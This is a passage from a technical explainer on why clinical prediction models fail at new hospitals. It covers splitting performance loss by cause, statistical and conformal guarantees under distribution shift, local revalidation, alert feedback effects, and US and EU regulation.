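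These diagrams are most useful before a model fails. Subbaswamy and Saria, whose *From development to deployment* (2020) discusses causality and "shift-stable" models for health care, have argued that developers should decide in advance which relationships are likely to hold elsewhere. Butler and colleagues follow them in recommending this, but concede that causal graphs of real systems are often wrong or incomplete. For example, developers would probably not have thought to include the reversed black and white in one Mount Sinai department's X-rays.

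### Splitting a drop in performance

When a model has already done worse somewhere, researchers can estimate how much of the loss came from the patient mix. Write L₀(x) for the model's average error on patients with inputs x at the old hospital, and L₁(x) for the same quantity at the new one. E₀ and E₁ are averages over each hospital's patients. The change in error then splits exactly into two parts:

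E₁[L₁] − E₀[L₀] = (E₁[L₀] − E₀[L₀]) + E₁[L₁ − L₀]

The part in round brackets comes from the new patient mix, and the last part from a changed relationship between inputs and outcome. In the earlier example, the model misclassifies 5% of patients under 60 and 20% of older ones, so its error rises from 8% to 14% when the share of older patients grows from a fifth to three-fifths. If the model misclassifies 25% of older patients at the second hospital instead of 20%, its error there is 17%. Six points of the nine-point increase come from the patient mix and three from the changed relationship.

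Singh, Xia and colleagues (2025) use this split in *Who experiences large model decay and why?* to look for groups of patients for whom a model has become much worse. They studied a model that predicts unplanned readmission, trained on data from an academic hospital and moved to a safety-net hospital, which serves many poor and uninsured patients. Accuracy fell by 6.1% on average. The method detected harm from both parts of the split. In one group, which made up about 42% of the new hospital's patients, accuracy fell by 15.4%.

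The input most strongly implicated in both parts was the number of earlier emergency visits. The researchers found that the two hospitals' data had been extracted differently. After they corrected this, the loss from the patient mix was no longer statistically significant. The apparent difference in population was therefore at least partly a difference in how visits were counted, much as with the change of item numbers in Boston. However, some loss from the patient mix may have remained, and the correction did not establish why the relationship with the outcome had also changed.

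In other cases the patients themselves differ. In *A hierarchical decomposition for explaining ML performance discrepancies*, Feng, Singh and colleagues (2024) examined another readmission model, trained on a safety-net hospital's general patients. When they applied it to heart failure patients at the same hospital, its accuracy fell from 70% to 53%, mainly because the mix of patients differed. Two groups of diagnoses contributed most, one related to drugs or toxic substances and the other to mental illness and substance use in remission. Clinicians found this plausible, since more than 80% of the hospital's heart failure patients reported current or past substance use. Comparing averages would have been much less informative, because nearly every input differed between the general and heart failure patients.

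The split depends on the order of the steps. In the example above, applying the new error rates to the old patients first would assign one point to the changed relationship and eight to the patient mix. One solution is to average over all possible orders, which assigns two points to the changed relationship and seven to the patient mix. These averages are called Shapley values.

*Causal Attribution of Model Performance Gaps in Medical Imaging Under Distribution Shifts* (Gordaliza, Molchanova and colleagues, 2025) applied Shapley values to networks that outline multiple sclerosis lesions on brain scans. The data were scans from 53 patients at four centres, with outlines by seven experts. When the networks were tested against a different expert's outlines, the method attributed an average performance loss of 7.4% to annotation and 1.6% to the scans. When they were tested on a different centre,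 it attributed 6.5% to the scans and 2.6% to annotation. Both times, the method correctly attributed more of the loss to the factor that had changed, but the results varied by more than these averages. With so few patients, the method is more useful for suggesting what to check first than for measuring each cause.

Splitting a performance loss by cause can also guide retraining. *Why did the Model Fail?* (2022) studied a model that predicts death in intensive care, trained in the American Midwest and tested in the South. Because earlier work had found only small losses in this setting, the researchers altered the ages of the training patients to create a larger shift. Correcting for age reduced the loss by 36.6%. A targeted repair can therefore help when age is known to be a cause, but the study doesn't show how often that happens in practice.

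### Testing on matched patients

Another approach is to weight the patients at the new hospital so that, as a group, they resemble the development patients, and then test the model. In *Rethinking external validation for the target population*, Azizmalayeri, Abu-Hanna and colleagues (2026) give more weight to patients if people like them were common in the development data but are rare at the new hospital. If the model does as well on the weighted patients as in internal validation, the drop in performance at the new hospital probably came from the patient mix. If it still does worse, the relationship between inputs and outcome may have changed, or the model may have been overfitted.

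To measure similarity, the researchers train an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses each patient's data and then tries to reconstruct it. It makes larger errors on patients unlike those it was trained on. A hospital could share a trained autoencoder with others without sending them its patient records.

They tried this on 10,693 patients at five Dutch hospitals who had received a new heart valve through a blood vessel. For each hospital in turn, they trained a regression model on patients from the other four to predict death within 30 days, then tested it at the hospital left out. Four of the five tests showed a gap between internal and external performance. After weighting, the gap shrank or disappeared at Hospitals 1, 3 and 4, but more of it remained at Hospital 5.

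Azizmalayeri and colleagues suggest that patients with the same inputs had a different risk of death at Hospital 5 than at the other four hospitals. Mortality was 2.7% at Hospital 5 and 3.4% at the others, and weighting raised Hospital 5's figure only to 2.8%. Lower mortality alone probably doesn't explain the worse result, because performance was measured with the Brier score, which tends to improve when deaths are rarer. Lower scores are better, and predicting the average risk for everyone would score about 0.033 at 3.4% mortality and 0.027 at 2.8%. A change in the effects of particular predictors could explain the gap, and so could chance, since only about 45 patients died at Hospital 5.

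Matching also cannot account for types of patients who appear in the development data but not at the new hospital, because weighting only changes how much each existing patient counts. More data from the same hospital may not fix this. A hospital that wants to use the model on its own patients still needs the unweighted result, because those are the patients it will treat.

### What a hospital can tell without outcomes

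A hospital can detect some changes before it knows any outcomes, such as older patients, a diagnosis code that has disappeared or more people crossing the alert threshold. It can also estimate the loss from a new patient mix, because E₁[L₀] combines the new hospital's inputs with error rates from the old one. In the example with older patients, this estimate would be 14%. The hospital could measure the other three points only once it knew which predictions were wrong.

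Castro, Walker and Glocker point out that prevalence can sometimes be estimated without outcomes too. If a model with a sensitivity of 60% and a specificity of 88% flags 12.9% of patients, about 1.8% of all patients should have the disease. But this estimate assumes that neither sensitivity nor specificity has changed. If specificity fell to 87%, the model would flag 13.8% of patients, and the same calculation would put prevalence at 3.8%, more than twice the true value.

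Only outcomes can show whether the risk for a given set of inputs has changed. An auditor who looked only at EuroSCORE's inputs between 2001 and 2011 would have expected mortality to rise, but it fell.

A hospital also needs outcome data to distinguish prevalence shift from other changes. If sensitivity and specificity at a fixed threshold differ clearly from their old values, more than prevalence has changed. To identify a change in outcome definition, the hospital needs the same patients labelled under both definitions, as Dutta and colleagues had at Mass General Brigham. Without both sets of labels, a new definition can produce the same numbers as a real change in the patients.

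## What the cases show about statistical certificates

Few of the developers in these cases issued a formal certificate. Most reported an AUC on held-out patients, sometimes with a confidence interval. Such an interval relies on the same i.i.d. assumption as a certificate, so the failures are also evidence about certificates. They do not refute the theorems behind certificates, which cover only new draws from the sampled distribution. The further assumption that the model's future patients would come from that distribution was wrong.

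### What the theorems cover

A test-set bound, such as Hoeffding's, limits the gap between a model's measured error and its error on new patients from the same population. Learning-theory bounds use the training patients instead, so developers need not hold any back for testing. But the margin widens with the number of models that training could have produced, as it also does when developers use the test patients to choose among several models. With 10,000 patients and 95% confidence, the margin is 1.4 percentage points for a single finished model and 3.0 for a million candidates listed in advance.

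Conformal prediction predicts a set of possible outcomes for each patient instead of a single answer. It guarantees that the set contains the true outcome with a chosen probability, such as 90%. The share of patients whose set contains the true outcome is called coverage.

A hospital starts with a finished model and some calibration patients whose outcomes it knows. It scores each patient as 1 minus the probability the model gave to the true outcome, so a high score marks a bad prediction. With 99 calibration patients and a target of 90%, the 90th lowest score becomes the threshold. The prediction set for a new patient includes every outcome that would score no higher than the threshold. If the new patient is exchangeable with the 99 calibration patients, the score for the true outcome is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among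 the lowest 90, in which case the set contains the true outcome. This probability holds even for a bad model, but the sets are larger.

Anyone who uses these results to guarantee performance at a new hospital must also assume that the hospital's patients come from the sampled distribution or are exchangeable with the calibration patients. That assumption cannot be proved mathematically, because it is about patients, scanners, codes and treatments. It was false when the pneumonia network was applied to X-rays from Indiana, and again when new diagnosis codes appeared in the records of Beth Israel's patients.

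### More patients, same wrong number

An estimate can be very precise and still not apply to the next patients. Zech and colleagues' trivial model, which scored each X-ray only by the hospital it came from, had an AUC of 0.861 (95% interval 0.855 to 0.866) on the pooled test set from NIH and Mount Sinai. That interval is sound, but the Indiana images all come from one hospital system, so the model would give every patient there the same score and its AUC would be exactly 0.5. Testing on a hundred times as many images from NIH and Mount Sinai would have narrowed the interval to about a tenth of its width, but the estimate would have stayed around 0.86.

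In the second case, the hospitals stayed the same. NOCOS, the COVID-19 mortality model from New York, was built from data on 12,163 patients, of whom 21.0% died. Hoeffding's inequality puts the death rate in the population those patients were drawn from within 1.2 points of that figure. In the second wave, 10.1% of patients at the same hospitals died. With 1.2 million first-wave patients, the margin would have been 0.12 points, but the second-wave rate would have been just as far from the first-wave rate. Butler and colleagues likewise point out that models trained on large datasets remain vulnerable when they are used somewhere other than where they were trained.

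A random split cannot reveal the problem, because a feature that predicts the outcome in the training data predicts it about equally well in the test data. This was true of the traces that hospitals left in the X-rays and of the old diagnosis codes in Yang and colleagues' replica of Epic's sepsis model.

Splitting the data by hospital or by year can expose such a feature only if the archive already contains the change. Beth Israel's records up to 2014 contained none of the new codes, so splitting them by year could not have revealed the change.

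### A bound that allows for a different hospital

Some theorems do allow the new patients to differ. The best known is by Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*. It concerns a model h from some class of models, trained in one setting (the source) and used in another (the target), with a yes-or-no outcome:

target error of h ≤ source error of h + D + λ

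Two models in the class may disagree about a different share of patients at the source than at the target. The divergence D is the largest such difference for any pair of models. (The original paper defines a quantity twice as large and halves it.) The joint error λ is the lowest sum of source and target error that any single model in the class achieves.

To prove the bound, let h* be the model with the lowest joint error. At the target, h can be wrong only where h* is wrong or where the two disagree, so its error there is at most the target error of h* plus their rate of disagreement. That rate is at most D higher than their rate of disagreement at the source. At the source, they can disagree only where one of them is wrong, so their rate of disagreement there is at most the sum of their source errors. Combining these inequalities gives the bound.

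Each term needs different data. The developer's own test patients are enough to estimate the source error. Estimating the divergence requires inputs from the target but no outcomes. Estimating the joint error requires outcomes from the target, and people who apply the bound usually assume this error is small.

The X-ray study shows that the bound can guarantee very little even when the joint error is small. Zech and colleagues' hospital detector correctly classified 99.9% of the NIH test images and misclassified at most 2 of 8,388 Mount Sinai images as NIH's. If the class of models includes that detector and a model that always outputs "no", their outputs differ on nearly every image from one hospital and almost none from the other, so D is at least 0.999. The bound then allows an error of 100% at the second hospital. The actual loss was much milder, with the NIH network's AUC falling from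 0.750 to 0.695.

Changing the outcome definition has the opposite effect. If a hospital keeps its patients and records but redefines sepsis, the inputs stay the same, so comparing them cannot reveal the change. D is zero, and the whole change is in λ. At Mass General Brigham, 5,832 encounters met the Sepsis-3 definition and 2,366 met SEP-1, so the two definitions disagree about at least 3,466 of the 198,494 encounters. Any model must be wrong about each of those under one definition or the other, so λ is at least 1.7 percentage points, which is large for an outcome that affects 2.9% of encounters under Sepsis-3.

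Other measures of distance also need the target's outcomes to track this kind of change. Bertsimas and colleagues suggest that hospitals choosing among published models prefer one developed on patients with a similar average outcome to their own. The difference in average outcome had a rank correlation of 0.80 with calibration error in patients who had surgery alone. But a hospital that has its patients' outcomes and the model's inputs can test the model directly on those patients and does not need a bound.

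### Four health systems are a sample of four

The relevant sample size for predicting how a model will do at another hospital is the number of hospitals it was tested at. Wong and colleagues tested the second Epic Sepsis Model on 227,091 encounters, but at only four health systems, where the AUCs were 0.82, 0.85, 0.90 and 0.92. The 95% interval for each AUC is 0.01 to 0.02 wide, and no interval contains another system's AUC.

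A prediction interval for a fifth system starts from the spread between the four. For k sites with mean m and standard deviation s, it is:

m ± t × s × √(1 + 1/k)

Here m is 0.873 and s is 0.046. The multiplier t, which allows for estimating the spread from so few sites, is 3.18 for four sites and a 95% interval. The interval runs from 0.71 to 1.04, or to 1 if capped at the highest possible AUC. The table also gives the interval with the results from Tufts and Mass General Brigham included, and the interval for the first Epic model at the nine hospitals in Lyons and colleagues' study.

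| Model | Sites | Encounters | Range of AUCs | 95% prediction interval for another site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second Epic model | 4 | 227,091 | 0.82–0.92 | 0.71–1 |
| Second Epic model, two more systems | 6 | 457,536 | 0.82–0.92 | 0.77–0.98 |
| First Epic model | 9 | 806,717 | 0.54–0.72 | 0.49–0.82 |

These intervals are rough because they assume that AUCs follow a bell curve across sites, count every site equally and ignore the small sampling error within each. The bell curve fits badly, since it gives an upper limit above 1, which no AUC can reach. Repeating the first calculation on the log odds of the AUC, which keeps the limits between 0 and 1, gives 0.62 to 0.97. The second row also mixes locally trained models with the untuned one at Tufts.

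Ten times as many patients at the same four systems would hardly change the first interval. Adding more systems would narrow it, but if the mean and spread stayed the same, it would still run from about 0.78 to 0.96 even with hundreds of systems.

A cruder argument does not require a bell curve. If five health systems are exchangeable, each is equally likely to have the lowest AUC, so the fifth has a one in five chance of doing worse than all of the first four. To reduce that chance to 5% for the next system, researchers would have to test 19 systems first.

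Both calculations repeat the original assumption of exchangeability, this time for hospitals. The four systems were not a random sample. All are large and have researchers able to run such a study, so the interval may not apply to a small rural hospital. The interval for the first Epic model, which comes from nine hospitals in one network, allows a partial check. It contains the AUCs from Michigan's 2021 study (0.63) and from Colorado (0.73). But when Wong and colleagues ran that model silently at their four systems, its highest AUC was 0.84, just outside the interval. They also defined sepsis differently from the earlier studies, so differences between the hospitals may not be the only reason.

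### Conformal coverage at new hospitals

Several recent studies tested conformal guarantees on patients from other sites. Hasan, Nayeem and Alghamdi (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware AI-Assisted Diabetic Retinopathy Grading from Fundus Images with Ordinal Conformal Prediction*, trained and calibrated networks to grade diabetic damage to the retina using photographs from an Indian eye hospital, then tested them on 455 photographs from another Indian eye clinic. The target coverage was 90%. With one network and the scoring rule described above, coverage was 90.5% on held-out photographs from the first hospital and 65.7% at the clinic.

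For severe disease, coverage at the clinic was 30.2%. Severe disease made up about 5% of the training images and 18% of the clinic's, but this change in case mix does not explain the whole shortfall, since coverage for the other grades together was only about 74%. A different rule, which allows only sets of neighbouring grades, raised coverage to 76.6% overall and 71.0% for severe disease, but its sets were larger, averaging 1.87 grades instead of 1.39.

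More calibration images would not have closed the gap. You, Ou and colleagues (2026), in *Missingness-Aware Conformal Prediction Under Cross-Hospital Distribution Shift*, prove a bound that makes the reason explicit. Leaving out a small term for tied scores, and with a single threshold for all patients, it is:

|expected coverage − target| ≤ shift + 1/(n + 1)

At any given threshold, the share of scores below it may differ between the calibration population and the population where the model is used. The shift term is the largest such difference across all thresholds. Only the second term depends on the number of calibration patients. It is 0.003 for the 366 images that Hasan and colleagues used for calibration, while the actual shortfall was 0.24. Because the scores depend on the true outcome, measuring the shift term requires outcomes from the new hospital.

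Recalibrating on local patients provides the clearest evidence that the assumption failed, not the theorem. *Noise-aware dynamic convolution for improved generalizability of retinal disease diagnosis* (Chutani and Yalavarthy, 2026) tested five networks at a hospital in Tehran that used the same scanner platform as the training hospitals. Coverage ranged from 75% to 88%, below the 95% target. Recalculating the thresholds on 10% of the Tehran patients, without changing the networks, raised coverage to about 95% for all five.

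The repair made the answers less specific. The researchers' own network gave a single diagnosis for 30% of patients, down from 90%, and the average number of diagnoses in its sets rose from 1.08 to 1.79 out of a possible three. Coverage fell in some tests but not all. It stayed around 96% without local calibration when the researchers trained the networks on a collection from several scanner makers and tested them on the first collection.

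Mehrtens, Bucher and Brinker (2025), in *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification*, found the same sequence in tissue slides. The guarantee held on test images from the three clinics that supplied the training data, failed at two other clinics, and held again after the researchers recalibrated on 1,000 images from those two clinics. It also failed when they kept the original clinics' images and changed only the proportion with tumours, so a change in prevalence alone can make the guarantee fail.

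A model's coverage can be close to its target without the model being useful. In *Evaluating Conformal Reliability of Pathway-Level Transcriptomic Signatures Under Cross-Cohort Shift* (Shukla, Tib and Garg, 2026), the researchers used gene activity in blood to predict death from sepsis. They left out one of four patient groups at a time and tested the models on that group. Average coverage was 56% for a model that used 7,660 individual genes and 91% for one that used 50 summary scores, against a target of 90%. But the second model's AUC was 0.56, so it ranked patients by risk only slightly better than chance. The averages are uncertain because two of the four groups had only 35 and 51 patients.

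Coverage can also be close to its target on average but far below it for patients who die. You et al. predicted death in hospital from the first day of intensive care, using records from 82 American hospitals and testing only at hospitals that had supplied no training or calibration patients. One of their models had 89.5% coverage against a target of 90%, but only 16.1% among patients who died. Fewer than 11% of patients died, so a method that predicted "survives" for everyone would have reached 89% coverage. When the researchers calibrated by predicted risk and outcome together, coverage of deaths rose to 90.8%, but the prediction for 63.7% of patients was then "survives or dies".

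Pooling hospitals can hide errors in the same way. You et al. construct an example with two hospitals and two patient groups in which coverage across both hospitals is exactly 90% for each group, but at each hospital it is 80% for one group and 100% for the other. A hospital that saw only the pooled figure would not know which of its patients were getting less than the promised 90%.

### What certificates are good for

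Certificates would have exposed some of the failures described earlier. The median new prognostic model for COVID-19 was based on 74 patients with the outcome. Even if its developers had kept all 74 for testing, Hoeffding's margin for sensitivity would have been 16 percentage points. Publishing that margin would have shown how uncertain the model's sensitivity was. A test-set bound also catches overfitting, one of the most common flaws in those studies, because a model that has fitted chance patterns does badly on fresh test patients.

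The guarantee is also useful where the assumption holds. Dutta and colleagues detected no drift in the second Epic model over five and a half months at Mass General Brigham, so a certificate issued in the first month would probably have remained valid for the rest. But that depended on the hospital staying the same, which nobody could have certified in advance.

Narrow error margins are useful even when a model fails, because they rule out chance as the explanation, as they did for NOCOS. A developer with only 100 patients could have attributed the failure to an unlucky sample.

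The assumption behind a certificate is also explicit, whereas readers of a bare AUC from a random split have to supply the same assumption themselves. But a hospital that buys a product with "90% guaranteed coverage" may never ask which patients the guarantee covers. The most direct remedy is to test the model again on the hospital's own recent patients, who are more like those the hospital will treat next.

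### Outside medicine

None of the theorems is specific to patients, so the argument applies wherever a model is used outside the setting that supplied its test data. Butler and colleagues say their ideas apply to data shifts in other disciplines, though they draw their examples from healthcare. The argument doesn't establish how much performance falls, and the few measurements from other fields differ enormously.

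*Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (2026) followed eight prediction tasks in supply chains through the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. Some tasks lost less than 1% of their coverage and others more than 70%. Standard tests detected a change in the data in all eight tasks, but their results had a correlation of at most 0.19 with the loss of coverage, so they were of little help in predicting how much coverage a task would lose.

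*The dashboard says “perfect”* reports coverage of 14.5% to 38.0%, against a target of 90%, for a standard network intrusion detector tested on data from another year. The loss was far smaller in *What Random Splits Measure in Polymer Glass-Transition Prediction*, where coverage was 89.9% in a random split and 85.1% on polymers whose chemical structures the researchers had kept out of training. The 65.7% at the Indian eye clinic lies between those results, so the size of the loss in medicine is a poor guide to its size in another field.

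## Repeating validation at each hospital and after each change

Van Calster and colleagues conclude that no prediction model is ever truly validated, because patients and measurements differ between places and change over time. They cite several models for diagnosing ovarian cancer, which were tested at 17 centres in seven countries. At specialised cancer centres 26% of patients had malignant tumours, compared with 10% at other hospitals. The models' AUCs ranged from 0.90 to 0.95 at the cancer centres and from 0.85 to 0.93 elsewhere.

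Clinicians can record answers to even a simple question differently. In another study of ovarian tumours, the share of patients recorded as using hormonal therapy ranged from about 0% to 20% depending on the clinician, partly because clinicians disagreed about what counted as hormonal therapy. Van Calster and colleagues would find good results from dozens of hospitals reassuring, but would not take them as a guarantee that a model will work at the next one.

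### Local tests and external tests

Youssef, Pencina and colleagues (2023) argue in *External validation of AI models in health should be replaced with recurring local validation* that each hospital should test a model before using it and regularly afterwards. One of their objections to external validation is that researchers often choose a dataset because it is available, even if its patients don't resemble those the model is meant for. In intensive care, for example, Rockenschaub and colleagues found that almost 80% of the studies with external validation used a version of MIMIC, whose patients all come from one Boston hospital.

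Youssef and colleagues also argue that many models should not be expected to work everywhere. They would question how a readmission model could do equally well in Palo Alto, Durham and Mumbai, where hospitals deliver care so differently. Their argument is good for models that use inputs such as antibiotic orders, but weaker for those that use age or oxygen saturation. For example, the 4C score ranked COVID-19 patients well in Britain, Italy and New Zealand.

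The main reply is that external studies show how much a model's results vary between hospitals, which a single local test cannot do. The first Epic model's AUC ranged from 0.54 to 0.72 at nine hospitals in one network. A hospital deciding whether to buy a model needs to know how much its performance varies before it has results of its own. Van Calster and colleagues therefore want more studies across many locations, as well as a local study before each hospital starts using a model. They agree that a single outside test proves little, and they question journals that require one with every new model, because researchers may then report only a favourable result.

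External studies also offer some protection to patients at hospitals that do little testing. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of American hospitals. The table covers those that used predictive models in 2024. Critical access hospitals are small and mostly remote.

| Type of hospital | Checked the accuracy of all or most models | Monitored all or most models in use |
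|---|---|---|
| Part of a multi-hospital system | 76% | 62% |
| Independent | 41% | 38% |
| Critical access | 59% | 47% |
| Not critical access | 74% | 61% |

These figures may be too favourable. Hospitals reported on themselves, and only about half of those surveyed responded. They could also count tests on data from their wider health system, so a rural hospital could answer yes if its parent system had tested the model mainly on patients in a city.

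Models often lack external validation too. *Bridging the Artificial Intelligence Translation Gap in Perioperative Pulmonary and Respiratory Complications* (Lee, In and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 59 publications on models for lung and breathing complications around surgery. Only nine tested a model at another institution. Lee and colleagues expect such models to reach patients sooner if they are developed and adapted locally than if they are distributed widely.

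### From a silent run to live alerts

Youssef and colleagues suggest that a hospital first run the model on the records of past patients whose outcomes it already knows. This is quick and can expose a gross failure, but staff may have completed or corrected those records after the model would have needed them.

The next step is a silent run, in which the model scores current patients but clinicians don't see the scores. The run shows whether each input arrives on time and under the right name. Once the outcomes are known, the hospital can calculate the AUC, compare predicted risks with observed rates, and count how many alerts each possible threshold would have produced.

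Dutta and colleagues ran the second Epic model silently at Mass General Brigham before the health system considered using it. This let the hospitals estimate the workload before any nurse received an alert. Across all encounters, a threshold of 9 gave the best balance of sensitivity and specificity, and 21% of encounters reached it. Among patients admitted from the emergency department, the best balance came at a threshold of 18, and 36% of these patients would still have triggered an alert. About four in five of those alerts would have been false.

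A hospital may use the silent run to choose a threshold or retrain the model on its own patients, as many users of the second Epic model do. It then needs to test the adjusted version on later patients, because testing it on the patients used for the adjustment would make the results look too good. If the new test is satisfactory, the hospital can turn on the alerts.

Local validation restores much of what a statistical certificate requires, because the test patients come from the same wards, scanners, laboratory and record software as the patients the hospital will treat next month. But nobody knows how long this match will last. A test at Beth Israel in September 2015 would have been a poor guide to a model's performance in October, when the diagnosis codes changed.

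Hospitals need to repeat validation after any change that could affect the model. Finlayson and colleagues recommend a committee that hears about such changes from the people who make them, such as IT staff replacing the record software or a laboratory introducing a new test. Before a software change, the committee would check that each of the model's inputs will still come from the right source, and afterwards it would watch the inputs and outputs for sudden shifts. It would also recheck the model when treatments or diagnostic criteria change.

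Some changes are easy to overlook. Finlayson and colleagues cite a study of a commercial program for detecting melanoma, in which specificity differed by up to 40% depending on the pen doctors had used to mark the skin. Clinicians may be the first to notice such effects, so they need a way to report strange results from a model.

Regular checks are meant to catch slower changes that nobody announces. *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction* tested a model that predicts which emergency patients will need a hospital bed. The model was trained on data from 2016 and 2017 and applied to the next six years. Its average AUC was 0.875 without retraining, 0.893 with retraining every six months and 0.892 with retraining every three months, so retraining every three months instead of every six brought no further benefit.

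The unchanged model's AUC was higher in those six years than in its training data (0.860), but its average daily error in the number of beds rose from 0.04 to 7.4. Most of the deterioration came between 2020 and 2022.

Checking more often also produces more false alarms. If each check has a 5% chance of signalling a problem when nothing has changed, a hospital that checks every three months for five years has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm. A stricter criterion would reduce that risk, but the hospital would take longer to notice a real decline.

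### How many patients a local test needs

In *Sample size considerations for the external validation of a multivariable prognostic model* (2015), Collins, Ogundimu and Altman tested six published models on samples of different sizes from one large dataset. They recommend that a validation sample include at least 100 patients with the outcome, and ideally 200 or more.

A large hospital can reach those numbers in weeks, but a small one may need years. Mass General Brigham includes two critical access hospitals, which together had 11,215 encounters during the five-and-a-half-month silent run. The table shows how many of these involved sepsis and how long the two hospitals would need, at the same rate, to reach the recommended minimums.

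| Definition of sepsis | Cases in 5.5 months | Months to reach 100 cases | Months to reach 200 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-3 | 102 | 5 | 11 |
| Adult Sepsis Event | 31 | 18 | 35 |
| SEP-1 | 19 | 29 | 58 |

If two hospitals have similar numbers of cases, each would need about twice as long to collect enough patients alone as they would together. When a hospital collects patients over several years, the earliest may no longer resemble the latest.

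Riley, Snell and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)*, consider the 100 and 200 rules only a starting point and calculate the number needed for each model separately. One of their examples is a model that predicts deterioration in hospital patients with COVID-19. Measuring its AUC with reasonable precision would take 149 patients who deteriorate, but measuring its calibration slope would take 408, in a sample of 949 patients.

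The larger sample matters because even a perfectly calibrated model can look miscalibrated in a small one. In their simulations of such a model, the observed risk at a given prediction typically varied between samples by 20 to 25 percentage points with 100 events and by 5 to 15 points with 408. The 408 figure doesn't transfer directly to sepsis, which is much rarer than deterioration was among those patients (43%). As a rough guide, though, the two rural hospitals would need almost two years to see that many Sepsis-3 cases.

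Small hospitals can learn something useful from fewer patients. The AUC at the two rural hospitals was 0.89, and its interval of 0.86 to 0.92 is narrow enough to rule out a result as poor as the first Epic model's 0.63 in Michigan. Counting alerts requires no sepsis cases. Sensitivity is harder to estimate precisely. If the model caught about 80% of the 102 cases, the 95% interval would run from roughly 71% to 87%. A small hospital could combine its patients with those of similar hospitals, though this could hide differences between them. Or it could adjust only the model's intercept, which takes less data than retraining.

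### When a useful model looks worse

Once clinicians act on a model's alerts, its measured performance depends on the effects of treatment as well as on how well it predicts. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 patients would have a complication under ordinary care. A model flags 150 patients, including 60 of those 100. After the alerts start, doctors treat every flagged patient, which prevents half of their complications.

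| | Silent run | Live alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, complication | 60 | 30 |
| Flagged, no complication | 90 | 120 |
| Not flagged, complication | 40 | 40 |
| Not flagged, no complication | 810 | 810 |
| PPV | 40% | 20% |
| Sensitivity | 60% | 43% |

The alerts have prevented 30 complications, yet the model appears to have become much worse. Retraining it on the new records could do harm, as recalibration could. If doctors treat only patients whose predicted risk is above 30%, and the retrained model predicts a 20% risk for the flagged patients, doctors would stop treating them and the 30 complications would no longer be prevented.

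Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, measured this distortion in simulations where the model's true performance stayed constant. When alerts raised the share of patients who got treatment by 16 percentage points, observed sensitivity was about 40% below its true value and observed PPV was about 65% below, so a true PPV of 40% would appear to be about 14%.

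Akhil Vaid and colleagues used data from 130,000 critical care admissions to simulate the effect of retraining. A model that predicts death lost 9% to 39% of its specificity after a single retraining (I.M. Matters, 2023). Models can also interfere with one another. When the simulated hospital used a kidney injury model before building a mortality model, the mortality model lost 8% to 15% of its specificity. IHPI's *What's the impact of predictive AI in the health care setting?*, a University of Michigan summary of the study, stresses that hospitals need to track which patients' care the predictions affected.

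Both sets of results depend on how often doctors follow the alerts and how well the treatment works. The distortion would be small for a model whose alerts mostly concern patients already receiving treatment, as many of the first Epic model's alerts did. It can also make a model look more accurate than it is, as may have happened in Houston, where alerts could prompt the orders that made them count as correct.

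A stable AUC does not prove that a model is safe either. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (2023) identifies conditions under which using a model harms patients even though it still ranks their risk well. For example, if doctors withhold intensive treatment from patients who a model predicts will die, more of those patients will die and the predictions will look correct. Hospitals therefore need to monitor patient outcomes as well as the model's predictive performance.

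One remedy is a hold-out set, a group of patients whose scores clinicians don't see. *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management* (2024) argues that safe updating requires recent data on patients treated without the model. But patients in the hold-out set lose any benefit of the alerts. Small hospitals would also learn little from a hold-out set, because holding out a tenth of patients at the two rural hospitals would have yielded about ten Sepsis-3 cases in five and a half months.

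Another option is to retrain on older records as well. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025) describes a study of MIMIC-IV data in which repeated updates could raise the false positive rate even while the AUC looked stable. Retraining on the full history worked better than updating on recent data alone. But the records least affected by the model are also the oldest, so they are the most likely to reflect outdated treatment.

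Ansari and colleagues instead estimate how many outcomes the alerts prevented. In the example above, the alerts led to treatment for 150 more patients, which lowered their average risk by 20 percentage points and so prevented 30 complications. Adding these back restores the PPV of 40%. The method closely recovered the true performance in simulations, but it requires a reliable estimate of the treatment's effect. It also allows only one prediction per patient, so it doesn't yet suit sepsis models that update their scores every 15 minutes.

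The negative predictive value, the share of unflagged patients who don't have the outcome, needs no correction as long as the model affects care only through its alerts. It is 95% in both columns of the table.

### Regulation in the United States and the European Union

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates some prediction models as medical devices. Under a law passed in December 2022, it can approve a manufacturer's plan for future changes, called a predetermined change control plan. The manufacturer describes the planned changes, how it will test them and what risks they carry. Once the FDA approves the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. Retraining a model for each hospital could be one such change. These plans are voluntary, and the FDA published final guidance on them for AI software in December 2024.

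Manufacturers must also report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions, but these reports are unlikely to reveal a gradual loss of accuracy. In September 2025, the FDA asked for public comment on how to measure the performance of AI devices in everyday use.

The EU's AI Act will require providers of high-risk systems to monitor their performance after sale, and organisations that use these systems to monitor their operation. An amendment in force since July 27, 2026 postponed the Act's high-risk duties to December 2, 2027 for some systems and August 2, 2028 for others, according to The National Law Review. The later date applies to AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices. The EU's separate rules on medical devices already require manufacturers to monitor their products after sale.
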